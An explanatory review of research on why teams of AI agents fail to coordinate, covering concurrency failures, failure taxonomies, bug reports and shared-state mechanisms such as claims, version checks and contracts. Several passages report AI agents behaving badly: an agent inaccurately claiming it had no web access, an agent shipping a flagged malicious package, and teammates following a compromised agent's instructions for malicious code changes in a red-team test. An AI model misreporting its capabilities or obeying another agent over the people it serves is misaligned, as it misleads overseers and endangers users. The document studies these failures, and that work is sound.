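Comparing a team with a single agent can't show why the team did worse, because the single agent has all the information, processes it in one context window and has no rival. A team may do worse because an agent lacks information, has it but doesn't use it, or has different goals from the other agents.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes an experiment that can test whether agents coordinate poorly because they lack information. Some pairs of agents get each other's requirements word for word and can also exchange messages, while other pairs have to ask. If the first group does much better, the other pairs were failing to share something important. If it does no better, the problem is how the agents use what they know. CooperBench can't distinguish these causes because each agent always starts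 with only its own feature description.

The clinic experiments come close to such a test, and the results depended on the model. The GPT-5.6 Sol team did nearly as well as the coordinator when each patient gave all the facts in one call, succeeding in 92.8 percent of cases compared with 96.8 percent. When the facts were spread over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 56.9 percent, while the coordinator's was 92.6 percent.

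Opus 5 teams trailed their coordinator by about the same amount in both conditions. In 57 percent of the cases where the facts were scattered and the team failed to book the patient in time, the agent handling the case had all the facts by its last action. These agents often booked a later day to avoid moving someone's routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to book it before ending the call, and to act on facts from other callers, such as relatives. With these instructions, the success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent.

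Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded in 81.0 percent of clinic cases, compared with 69.5 percent for agents that could. Both groups could read and write shared patient notes, so the agents without messaging could still pass on information.

A message can also arrive too late to affect a decision. In 94 to 99 percent of completed runs in the group-booking setting, the agent that placed the order already had the user's request or another agent had sent it. But only 47 to 67 percent of completed runs had the request in the ordering agent's context window when it placed the order. The order honoured the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when it was in the context window, compared with 19 to 36 percent when it wasn't.

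Paliskara and colleagues tested a remedy by repeating failed Claude runs. In one version, the software accepted no orders until the agent had read all its waiting messages.

| Rerun of failed runs | Opus 5 honoured the request | Sonnet 5 honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Agent must read its messages before ordering | 73.1% | 62.3% |

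Many failed runs succeeded when rerun with no change. Compared with those unchanged reruns, the rule raised the success rate by about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Choosing one agent to place the order made almost no difference, because that agent could still order before reading its messages. Even with the rule, more than a quarter of the Opus 5 reruns failed, so reading the request did not guarantee the agent would act on it.

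Agents with conflicting goals need a decision about whose goal comes first. In the merge queue, the agents could not all get their changes in before the deadline, and on their own they rarely put the most valuable changes first. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent that dropped the last change on the list. The teams then achieved 97 percent of the best possible value, more than the coordinator did. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead agent if they knew the order. The three agents rewriting the backend had no such ranking, so they had to ask a human or invent a contest.

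## Failures found in execution traces and bug reports

An execution trace records what each agent read, said and did in one run. Researchers can read many traces and sort the failures by type. Bug reports come from people who were building or using a system when something went wrong. Both can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

### Labelling 1,642 traces

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from seven open-source frameworks for running teams of agents. The teams worked on benchmark tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models much weaker than today's best.

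Six experts first read 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noted every kind of failure they saw. This produced a list of 14 failure modes called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Three annotators then labelled traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

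OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. On a test set, it found 77 percent of the failures that people had marked, and it was correct on about 83 percent of the failures it marked.

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing recent conversation history | 2.8% |
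| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Guessing instead of asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding useful information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
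| | Checking the result only in part or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100 percent, so they appear to be percentages of all failures rather than of all runs. Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32 percent. Later papers often quote 36.9 percent, which comes from an earlier version of the study with only about 200 traces.

The largest failure mode in the misalignment category, in which an agent acts against its own reasoning, involves only one agent. Excluding it lowers the category's share to 19 percent. The modes closest to hidden state are lost history, restarted conversations, guessing, withholding and ignoring, which together make up about 15 percent.

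These figures depend heavily on which frameworks are in the sample. More than a third of the traces came from the framework AG2, and all of AG2's traces were from mathematics problems or exam questions. On one set of programming tasks, the framework MetaGPT had at least 60 percent fewer design and misalignment failures than another framework, ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

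Choosing the right label for a failure can also be hard. In one run, a phone agent had the rule for formatting usernames, and a supervisor agent had the user's login details. The phone agent never mentioned the rule, and the login failed repeatedly. Cemri and colleagues label this withholding, but the supervisor also failed to ask for clarification.

A failure labeled in a trace may not have caused the run to fail. Verification failures, for example, were common even in successful runs. Changing the system and running it again gives better evidence of cause. When Cemri and colleagues made ChatDev keep working until one agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, it succeeded on 13 of 32 tasks, up from 8 with the same model.

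### Bug reports from 21 projects

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, started with 22,848 closed GitHub issues (bug reports, questions and requests that people post on a project's page) from 21 popular projects. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern teams of agents, and the lead author cut these to 944 by hand.

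The sample probably leaves out some relevant reports. In a pilot test on 500 issues, the model's choices matched those of two human readers 90.4 percent of the time, but the counts imply that it missed 20 of the 102 issues the readers considered relevant. In the full study, the lead author seems to have reviewed only the issues the model picked.

Problems with orchestration and execution, such as agents running in the wrong order, made up 22.0 percent of the sample. Memory and state problems came second, at 14.7 percent. They included 42 reports of context loss and 36 of state inconsistency, together about 8 percent of the sample.

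Context loss means that information the team has stored doesn't reach a later agent. One user reported that "team shared context is lost whenever moving on to subsequent agent". State inconsistency means that agents see different versions of the same information, or that one agent can't see what another has saved. Context loss also appears as a separate type under orchestration, so 42 is not the total.

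In many of these cases, the fault was in the software around the model. For example, agents in a project called PraisonAI kept using the web address example.com instead of the one the user had specified. The software had never passed the user's address to the agents' tools, which fell back on a built-in default, so the agents appeared to be ignoring an instruction.

Other reports describe faults that arise when agents work in parallel. In Adk-python, several agents updated a shared record at once, and the software merged their updates incorrectly and lost some of them.

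Bug reports show that these failures happen to people using the software, but not how often. Nobody knows how many runs went well, and a popular project will get more reports than an obscure one with the same faults. People also report only what they notice, so if one agent silently erases another's work and the program still runs, they may never report it.

Rehman and colleagues could identify a cause for only 57.2 percent of the reported issues, and 27 of the 128 unsolved ones were hard to reproduce. Both studies largely leave out companies' private systems. Cemri and colleagues considered including Manus, a commercial agent system, but such platforms may not give researchers access to full traces.

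### Four failures of timing

The lost contributions in Adk-python resemble a problem database engineers have studied for decades. Concurrency means several parties working at the same time, often on the same data, and concurrency control is the set of methods for stopping them from interfering with one another. Yang and colleagues describe four concurrency failures in teams of agents. The table adds times and some details to their examples.

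| Failure | 10:00 | 10:01 | 10:04 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale read | A reads a server's address in config.yaml | B writes a new address to config.yaml | A writes a program that uses the old address | The program can't connect |
| Lost update | A and B both read utils.py | B fixes a bug and writes the whole file back | A speeds up another function and writes the whole file back | B's fix is gone |
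| Stale correction | A sends a plan to B and C, and C reads it | B sends a correction, but C is already working | C writes code that follows the original plan | C's code doesn't fit the corrected plan |
| Mismatch between message and world | In a building game, A puts wood in a chest and tells C | B takes the wood | C reads A's message and goes to the chest | C has no wood to build with |

In the stale read, A's information about the address is stale from 10:01, and A received no notice of B's change. A relies on an unspoken convention that settings stay the same while someone is building on them. The renaming of f_A was the same kind of failure.

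In the lost update, A's copy of the file also goes stale at 10:01, but A doesn't need anything that B changed. A erases B's fix by writing back the whole file, which is safe only if one agent edits the file at a time. Both agents write files back this way without having agreed to. The bug that B reported as fixed returns, but this is easy to miss because A's function works and the program runs. Git would normally have kept both edits if the agents had worked on separate branches, since they changed different functions.

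In the stale correction example, C takes silence to mean that the plan still stands, but its copy is out of date from 10:01 until it reads the correction. Sending the correction to everyone at once doesn't solve this, because agents read their messages at different times. The group-booking agents that placed orders before reading their messages failed in a similar way.

A's message was true when A sent it, but it no longer matches the world. C follows the convention that a message remains true until someone withdraws it, and has not checked this one. B had no reason to send a correction, because B didn't know that C wanted the wood.

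### Why long thinking times matter

In all four failures, something changes between when an agent gets its information and when it acts. Ordinary programs have the same weakness, but the gap is usually tiny. Yang and colleagues note that a database transaction takes only microseconds.

If other agents change a file once every ten minutes on average, a program that writes ten milliseconds after reading the file would act on an outdated version about once in 60,000 attempts. An agent that thinks for two minutes between reading and writing would do so about 18 percent of the time, by the formula for stale readings. If its work depended on five such files, at least one would be outdated 63 percent of the time.

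Many changes are harmless, so the failure rate would be lower than these figures. But a programmer could often ignore the first risk, while a team of agents can't safely ignore the others. Models that get better answers by thinking for longer are more exposed than models that think faster.

### Are communication failures really concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures other researchers attribute to poor communication or coordination are fundamentally concurrency failures. To support this, they assign a cause to each failure category they take from other studies. For example, they attribute MAST's misalignment category to stale reads and inconsistent state.

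This shows that concurrency could explain these failures, but not how often it did. Measuring that would require checking the traces for what changed between each agent's reading and its action.

MAST is weak evidence for the argument. Only 30 of its 1,642 traces come from HyperAgent, the one framework that Cemri and colleagues describe as running agents in parallel. Most of the other frameworks pass work from one agent to the next or have agents take turns talking. An agent in such a team can still act on an old reading, but long thinking times matter much less if its partners are waiting. In the login failure, the supervisor didn't know the username format, which never changed.

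The other failure rates in the table come from *Silo-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents had to combine scattered information. Agents submitted their answers too early in 37.2 percent of failures, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a rule making agents wait for one another. *Silo-Bench* itself concludes instead that agents actively exchange information but fail to integrate it. Early submission fits both explanations, because an agent may answer before a message arrives, or it may have every message and not realise that its answer is incomplete.

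Cemri and colleagues attribute misalignment to agents' failure to model what their partners need to know. *ToMAS* (2026) similarly describes the category as a failure to track other agents' roles, knowledge and intentions. Both explanations are interpretations of the labels, and we can't tell from the labels which one is right.

A better test is to give agents the same tasks but have them work in sequence, or make them read the latest information before acting. Failures that disappear were probably due to timing. Two experiments from the previous section come close to this test and suggest that both explanations are partly right. CooperBench teams broke features when they worked in parallel but not when they worked in sequence, while some group-booking runs still failed after software made the agents read their messages first.

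The bug reports give some direct evidence of concurrency failures, but they don't show that these failures make up a large share of the total. Rehman and colleagues classify concurrency issues as a separate type. It contains at most 40 of the 944 reports, since the two largest types in its category contain 62 and 40. Some concurrency failures probably appear under other types, such as state inconsistency. Others may be missing from the reports because they depend on exact timing, which makes them hard to reproduce and easy to mistake for a model's random errors.

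Better handling of state would not fix a wrong plan or a misread message. Cemri and colleagues describe a ChatDev team that was told to write a word-guessing game with a new random word each day and no fixed word list, but wrote a fixed list anyway. The instruction hadn't changed, so rereading it would have helped only if the agents had then understood and followed it.

### When agents share no files

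Yang and colleagues limit their argument to agents that read or change the same things. They say poor reasoning, planning or communication may do more to hold back other teams of agents.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied teams of AI agents in more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had private files that no other agent could overwrite. The agents could communicate only by message.

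Some timing failures remained because messages can still arrive too late. Lead agents often filed their final document before getting replies from the partners they had contacted, and this happened more often in larger teams.

Other failures occurred because agents did not ask or check. In one legal task, an agent wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, although a partner it had never contacted had it. In another case, an agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. Its partners accepted the claim and stopped trying.

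Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent tested a partner's factual statement by fetching a source again or repeating a query, though agents sometimes reran a partner's calculations. The absence of other checks may partly reflect the setup, since only one agent had web access in some scenarios. Their automated tagging may also have missed some cases, and they limit their conclusions to which failures occur, not how often.

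In several runs, an agent had the right information and still did the wrong thing. A shopping agent saw warehouse records showing that an item was in stock, noticed that they contradicted the seller's claim of an 18-day wait, and gave up on the purchase anyway. In a software release, one agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the warning could not stop the release, and the agent responsible for the release shipped the package.

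## Trials of shared, machine-readable state

The "BLOCK" warning failed to stop the malicious package because no program acted on it. In 2026, several research groups tested systems in which software acts on what agents record. The software can deny a request for a file that another agent has reserved, reject an edit based on an outdated reading, or compare finished code with what its author promised. The renamed function example shows what each method can catch.

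### The renamed function again

Agent A is adding a call to f_A in main.py while agent B renames f_A to func_A in utils.py.

With claims, each agent reserves a file before writing to it and releases it when done. In the example, A claims main.py and B claims utils.py. Both claims succeed, but the program still breaks.

A claim can prevent the error only if it covers what an agent relies on as well as what it edits. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system in which each agent first declares the project version it is starting from, the code it will change and the things it depends on. If A lists f_A as a dependency and B renames it, the system marks A's declaration as stale, and A cannot write until it revises the declaration and the software approves it again.

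A version check on main.py alone would miss the error, because nobody else has changed that file. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) extends the check to everything an agent has read. Agents fetch files through a server, which logs the version each agent receives. When A tries to save main.py, the server finds that A received version 7 of utils.py, which is now at version 8. It refuses the edit, and A has to read utils.py again.

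If A saves main.py first, the server will accept B's rename unless it has logged B reading main.py, which B may have had no reason to do.

Automatic merging combines simultaneous edits character by character, using a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT). Every copy ends up with the same text, whatever order the edits arrive in. In the example, the merged text keeps both agents' edits, including A's call to a function that no longer exists.

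A checked commitment is a promise that software can compare with the finished work. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, in which agents cannot send each other messages. Instead, B records a contract that gives the function's name, how to call it and what it returns, and A registers that it uses f_A. If B then submits utils.py without f_A, the software rejects the file because the promised name is missing. B can revise the contract, but the software then stops A from finishing until A has read the revision and registered again, and A still has to correct its own code.

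| Mechanism | What happens | When it stops the error |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on the file being edited | The agents claim different files | Never |
| Claim that also lists dependencies | B's rename makes A's declaration stale | Before A writes |
| Version check on the file being edited | main.py is unchanged, so the check passes | Never |
| Version check on every file read | The server sees that utils.py has changed | When A tries to save |
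| Automatic merging | Both edits survive | Never |
| Recorded contract | The software rejects B's file, or makes A read the revised contract | When B submits, or before A finishes |
| Running the combined program | The import of f_A fails | After both have finished |

The three mechanisms that catch the error early depend on a record of what A relies on or what B has promised. S-Bus builds that record automatically, while the other two need an agent to declare it.

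### Claims in a shared workspace

Cho and Lee tested file claims with agents that had to build server programs from scratch. In AgentRoom, the agents share a folder with automatic merging. They have five tools for claiming a file, releasing it, posting a message to everyone, reading messages, and seeing which files the others hold and what they are doing. Each agent is instructed to check what the others hold and are doing first, then claim the files it plans to write, and choose different ones if a claim is rejected.

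The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a financial ledger with at least 15 files in ten minutes. A language model scored each result from 0 to 1 for specification coverage, signs of correctness, code quality and testing.

| Arrangement | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, design and coding in sequence | 6 | 0.333 |
| Two agents in separate folders, combined afterwards | 12 | 0.456 |
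| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
| Two agents with only the shared folder | 11 | 0.575 |
| Shared folder and instructions to collaborate, no tools | 7 | 0.588 |
| Full AgentRoom, two agents | 14 | 0.669 |

Two agents working in separate folders did worse than one agent. If both wrote a file with the same name, the later version replaced the earlier one, so a rough sketch could overwrite a partner's finished work.

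Across four tasks and three models, single agents gave up early and left little more than a one-file sketch in 40 of 131 runs (31 percent), compared with 5 of 94 AgentRoom runs (5 percent). But a pair has two chances to avoid this. If agents gave up independently, and a pair failed only when both did, the rate would fall to about 10 percent without any coordination. The pairs also used about twice as much computing time. For both reasons, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the claims and messages.

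Adding the tools raised the average score from 0.588 to 0.669, but with so few runs, the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. With Claude Haiku 4.5, pairs with only the shared folder scored 0.657, and pairs with the full AgentRoom scored 0.662.

The judge was also Sonnet 4.6, and it saw at most 30 kilobytes of each project. Two other models ranked a sample of the results similarly, so the rankings are less likely to reflect a quirk of one judge, but all three models read the code without running it. Cho and Lee later ran the finished ledgers and tested ten functions in each. Full AgentRoom ledgers passed 5.06 on average, shared-folder ledgers 4.91, solo ledgers 3.67 and combined ledgers from separate folders 1.00. In the shared folder, agents could see each other's files as they appeared, and by this measure that setup achieved nearly all of the gain over a single agent.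 Cho and Lee conclude that explicit coordination is the key design choice, but these results could be explained at least as well by agents seeing each other's work.

Larger teams scored lower, averaging 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four, which is below the score for one agent. The number of messages grew faster than team size, but no experiment tested whether that caused the decline.

Agents did not always respect the claims. In 65 runs with usable logs, an average of 11 percent of the changed files had no claim from anyone. Runs with at least one unclaimed file scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.58 for the others. This is only a correlation, but a strict, software-enforced lock could be harmful. In one run, an agent fixed a one-line error in a partner's file that was blocking all the tests, then apologised. A lock would have prevented the repair.

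Cho and Lee also compared the claim tool with claims written as ordinary messages. In one of the two message-only runs, both agents announced their claims at the same time, neither noticed the conflict, and the result scored 0.088. All seven runs with the claim tool succeeded. With the tool, the second agent to ask for a file gets an error it cannot easily overlook. Two message-only runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

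### Deciding who can work at the same time

Claim Plane enforces its claims and can stop agents from starting incompatible work. In the follow-up study, also titled *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash agents worked on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, half labelled as conflicting and half as conflict-free. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, first predicted which parts of the code each feature would need. The strict version reserved all of those parts at the start. The flexible version reserved only the parts certain to change, and agents could gain access to the other predicted parts when needed. Every pair ran three times under each arrangement.

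| Arrangement | Both features worked | Conflicting pairs | Clean pairs | Runs in which agents took turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no claims | 23.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Strict claims | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 96.7% |
| Flexible claims | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 40.0% |
| Always taking turns | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% |

Strict claims more than doubled the success rate, almost entirely by making the agents take turns. A fixed turn-taking rule did just as well and, because it needed no predictions, cost about a quarter as much. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The 30 pairs come from only seven tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 10 to 60 percentage points.

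A better selector could still be useful. The clean pairs did equally well in parallel and in sequence, so a system that recognised every conflict correctly would also reach 50 percent while running half the pairs in parallel.

The flexible version came closer to this but blocked 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to change code outside its declaration. In 45 of those cases, the declaration included the right file but not the right lines. Agents often find out what they need to change only after they start, so they cannot declare it in advance, and the system had no procedure for approving unexpected changes.

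Nikolaev's earlier six-pair trial had looked more promising, because strict claims succeeded with all six pairs and fixed turn-taking with four. But the difference was probably chance, since both arrangements made the agents take turns every time.

### Refusing work based on an old reading

Khan illustrates S-Bus with four agents fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. One agent writes a script to change the database and another writes tests, both after reading a shared description that says the database is PostgreSQL. A third agent then changes the description to SQLite. Without a check, the first two agents save work that is internally consistent but written for the wrong database, and no error appears. S-Bus rejects the work of both agents until they have read the new description.

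Khan also reports that four agents writing to one shared record silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials run without protection. But the section the paper cites for this result describes a case study with no conflicts.

Stronger evidence comes from a test in which groups of four agents planned data systems for eight industries. Without the check, 590 of 639 saved contributions were based on a version that another agent had since changed. With the check, none of 638 were, because the server refuses any such contribution. The rate without the check was high largely because the test had all four agents write at once to records that the others were reading.

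A check against stale reads did not make the work measurably better. In 600 runs where each agent wrote to its own record, a model judged every result coherent, with or without the check. When all four agents had to write to one record, the judge found contradictions in all 90 runs with the check and in 77 of 90 without it. Agents retried refused edits, so more edits went through and the record filled up with conflicting instructions, such as holding 65 percent of a portfolio in shares and then 60 percent. The agents and the judge both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, and Khan did not compare the judge's ratings with people's.

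The log shows what the server delivered, which may differ from what the model used. In one experiment, an agent stopped reading the shared record after the fifth step and kept working from the text it had seen at the start. Its edits still passed the version check because they carried the current version number. Groups with such an agent produced corrupted results less often (29.1 percent) than groups in which every agent was up to date (40.6 percent). Khan attributes this to agents reading the same current text tending to propose the same fix, while the outdated agent worked on something else.

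Agents also often mention records they have not just read. In a larger test, 73.9 percent of references to shared records had no matching fetch in the same step. S-Bus covers most of these by keeping a log of each agent's fetches for the whole session. Khan also tried a program that scanned an agent's output for such references and fetched the latest version of each record. This brought the log up to date, but the model had already written its answer and did not revise it. All 20 trials ended in corruption, as they did with no check.

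### Checking code against a recorded promise

Xue and colleagues tested AECP by having teams of three agents build Python libraries from written descriptions. Across five models and three benchmarks, the AECP teams passed an average of 52.1 percent of hidden tests, compared with 47.1 percent for a single agent. Teams that had the same plan and could exchange ordinary messages passed about 41 percent, a figure calculated from AECP's 28.2 percent relative advantage over them.

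Contracts also let agents work in parallel before all the code exists. Once B has promised a function, the software creates an empty placeholder with the right name and arguments, so A can import it while B is still writing the real one. AECP attaches other useful findings to the code they concern. If an agent finds that a function returns nothing for an unknown user, the software shows this to any agent that later opens the function, so agents don't have to remember an old message or work out when it applies.

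With Claude Opus 4.6 on one of the benchmarks, the software found a broken contract in 54 percent of tasks. AECP differs from the message-based teams in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement in test results came from the contracts.

The contract check also reads the code without running it, so a function with the promised name, arguments and type of result can pass even if it sorts a list in the wrong order. Catching that error would take a test of the function's behaviour.

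The advantage over a single agent was inconsistent. With Claude Opus 4.8, AECP scored 0.70 to a single agent's 0.71 on one benchmark, and 0.68 to 0.65 on another. Single agents with Opus 4.6 did best on easy tasks. When a lead agent chose the team size based on how the parts of the program depended on each other, it assigned only one worker to 39 of 104 tasks. On those tasks, the single worker matched the score of a three-agent team in 46 percent less time.

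### Goals, interpretations and reasons

These systems expose files, versions, claims and interfaces, but mostly leave out why an agent is making a change. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* tests how much this omission matters. Two agents each receive a request from a different developer, and by default neither knows the other exists. In 85 of the 155 tasks, straightforward implementations of the two requests conflict in the same piece of code, although one design can satisfy both. In the other 70, the agents write separate parts that have to work together.

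The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks, a mixture of both types.

| Arrangement | Success on clashing requests | Success on parts that must fit | Token cost on clashing requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Free messaging | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
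| Messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| Messaging, with the partner's request supplied | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

Telling agents about each other made no statistically significant difference. Six combinations of other models and coding tools showed much the same pattern on the clashing requests. One agent had an average success rate of 60 percent, while two agents averaged 19 percent whether or not they knew about each other.

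Giving each agent its partner's request had a much larger effect, raising success on the clashing requests from 20 percent with messages alone to 56 percent. This suggests that the agents had lacked information about each other's goals. However, the instructions in this version also told the agents to solve both problems together, which may explain part of the improvement. In 15 percent of conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

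A recorded interface could have caught many of the failures on parts that had to fit together. In 53 percent of those failures, the code merged cleanly, but the two halves had mismatched names, function arguments or data shapes. Clashing requests were harder to check, because software can test an agent's work against its partner's goal only if someone has recorded that goal. In 58 percent of the failures on clashing requests across the parallel arrangements, each agent's code passed the tests for its own request, but no way of combining the two passed both sets. Even when each agent could run the final tests for its own request, the pairs succeeded only 38 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for one agent with both sets.

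Agents can also agree in writing and still act differently. In 59 percent of conversations about clashing requests, they agreed on specific names, interfaces or owners for the code. But about a third of all messages were never read, and only 21 to 23 percent were read before the recipient's first edit. Requiring agents to read waiting messages before acting, as the group-booking experiment did, would address the delay but would not ensure that both agents understood the agreement the same way.

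More information about a partner's work sometimes did harm. When agents worked one after the other, the second overwrote the first's work in 15 percent of handovers without access to the edit history and 30 percent with it. The history showed what had changed and who had changed it, but not the request behind the changes. The second agent often compared the earlier edits with its own request, took them for failed attempts to meet it, and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes assumed the same code was part of the existing program and built on it.

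### Tokens, waiting and deadlock

Sharing state can use many tokens if the software sends every agent a full copy at every step. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the example of five agents that take 50 steps each with a shared plan of 8,192 tokens. Sending the whole plan each time uses 5 × 50 × 8,192, or about two million tokens. The software can instead tell agents only that their copy is out of date and let them fetch the new version when they need it. If the plan changes five times and every agent fetches every version, including the first, the total falls to 5 × 6 × 8,192, or about 246,000 tokens.

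In Parakhin's simulations, delivering the shared text took 84 to 95 percent fewer tokens, depending on how often the text changed. The percentage reduction in a team's total token use would be smaller, because once an agent has fetched a document, the document takes up space in its context window at every later step. AECP sends information only where it is relevant, but its teams still used 46 percent more tokens than a single agent.

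Version checks also slow agents down, because an agent whose edit is refused may have to think through its work again. In one of Khan's experiments, saving all 40 contributions took a median of 131 seconds. Letting the last write win took 38 seconds but kept only ten contributions. When agents competed to edit a single record, an agent in a group of four had to allow for up to eight attempts to have a 95 percent chance of saving its edit, and an agent in a group of 32 had to allow for up to 28. When each agent had its own record, one attempt was enough.

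Long thinking times make this worse. By the formula for stale readings, an edit that takes *T* minutes succeeds with probability exp(−*rT*), so the agent needs exp(*rT*) attempts on average. With one change every 6.7 minutes (*r* = 0.15), a four-minute edit takes about 1.8 attempts, while a 20-minute edit takes about 20 attempts, or nearly seven hours of work. An agent with a long edit would do better to reserve the file first, although the others then have to wait.

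Reservations can lead to deadlock, as in the dining philosophers problem. For example, agent A may have reserved main.py and need utils.py, while agent B has reserved utils.py and needs main.py. Agents can avoid this by requesting everything they need in a single step, but they often don't know what they will need.

Another remedy is a lease, a reservation that expires after a fixed time. However, an agent may still be working when its lease runs out. If A takes 12 minutes on a 10-minute lease, and B reserves the file after the lease expires, A's late edit could damage B's work. Nikolaev's design gives each new lease a higher number than the last and rejects any edit that carries an old number.

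Agents can also delay each other when both drop their claims to the same work. In one AgentRoom run with four agents, two had claimed the same two files through messages. One dropped its claim to resolve the conflict, and three seconds later the other did the same. No agent had a claim on the files until the second agent claimed them again 12 seconds later.

*CoAct* lets agents search and read independently but has them decide together before taking any action that changes the shared environment. Its teams did better than a single agent in four kinds of task, though adding more agents did not always help.

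### When the record is wrong

A shared record can mislead agents if it is out of date or was never true. In the same four-agent AgentRoom run, an agent claimed transactions.ts after one minute but had not created it nearly five minutes later. The claim showed which agent was supposed to write the file, but not whether anyone was working on it. A partner finally wrote the file to avoid a delay.

AECP addresses part of this problem by letting an agent attach a small test to a finding. The software runs the test before sharing the finding and rejects the finding if the test fails. It still shares findings without a test, but labels them as unchecked.

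An agent that trusts a shared record too much may make more mistakes than it did with less reliable messages. Suppose 5 percent of a partner's messages are wrong and the agent checks half of the messages, so it acts on a wrong one 2.5 percent of the time. If a shared record is wrong only 3 percent of the time but the agent never checks it, the agent's error rate rises to 3 percent. None of the trials measured how often agents stopped checking once they had a shared record.

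A partner may also put false or harmful information into the record on purpose. Xue and colleagues told one agent to pass instructions for malicious code changes to its teammates. With ordinary messages, the instructions reached other agents in 19 of 20 cases, and at least one agent followed them in eight. With AECP, none got through, because the compromised agent tried to send them in a message and AECP doesn't let agents send messages. The researchers did not test what would happen if the agent wrote the instructions into a contract, a finding or the shared code.

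### Privacy and prices

Knowing the partner's goal helped most on the clashing requests, but that goal may also be what the partner's user least wants to share. Agents that act for competing firms, or for different patients of the same doctor, cannot simply publish their goals. Even a log of what they read could be revealing. If it showed that one firm's agent had repeatedly opened a file about a supplier, it could suggest a planned takeover without showing any of the file's contents.

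Some coordination needs much less disclosure. A version number shows that a file has changed without revealing what it contains, and a contract can describe how to call a function without explaining its purpose. These would be enough to prevent the error with the renamed function, but two agents with clashing requests need to know something about each other's goals to find a design that satisfies both.

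The reliable shared state that stops coding agents from breaking each other's programs could also help sellers keep prices high. A shared feed of current prices would expose any price cut at once, as the public board did in Anthropic's pricing game. A checkable commitment to match any cut immediately would deter cuts further, because rivals could verify the threat. None of these coding trials tested such a market.

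## Logs as evidence of what agents acted on

A version check or a recorded contract can stop an error only if it was in place before the agents started work. When an error gets through, a developer has to work out from the log what information each agent had when it acted. Many logs keep only what the agents wrote, which leaves out most of their hidden state.

### What a log must hold

For each action, a useful log records which agent acted and when, which files it had read and in which versions, which messages had reached it, what it did and what happened. Here is an invented log for the f_A example:

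```
{"time": "10:04", "agent": "B",
 "files_read": [{"file": "utils.py", "version": 7, "time": "10:01"},
                {"file": "main.py",  "version": 3, "time": "10:02"}],
 "messages_received": [],
 "action": "write utils.py", "new_version": 8, "result": "saved"}

{"time": "10:06", "agent": "A",
 "files_read": [{"file": "utils.py", "version": 7, "time": "10:00"},
                {"file": "main.py",  "version": 3, "time": "10:00"}],
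 "messages_received": [],
 "action": "write main.py", "new_version": 4, "result": "saved"}

{"time": "10:07", "agent": "test program",
 "files_read": [{"file": "utils.py", "version": 8, "time": "10:07"},
                {"file": "main.py",  "version": 4, "time": "10:07"}],
 "messages_received": [],
 "action": "run main.py", "result": "error: utils.py has no f_A"}
```

A wrote main.py at 10:06 after reading version 7 of utils.py, which had been out of date since version 8 appeared at 10:04. A's message list was empty, so A had not ignored a warning from B. B's search missed A's new call because B had read main.py before A added it.

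A log of only the agents' outputs would contain B's rename, A's edit and the error. A developer could see that the name had changed, but not why A used the old one. A might have read utils.py before the rename, overlooked the new name, ignored a message, or guessed the name without opening the file. Making A reread the file just before writing would help if A had read it before the rename, but not if A had read the renamed file and overlooked the new name.

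A simple program can find stale reads in the fuller log by comparing the versions each agent had read with the latest versions when it wrote. It would also flag harmless changes, such as a corrected comment in utils.py, so somebody still has to judge which ones mattered. Khan's trials also showed that the model may not use what the software delivered to the agent.

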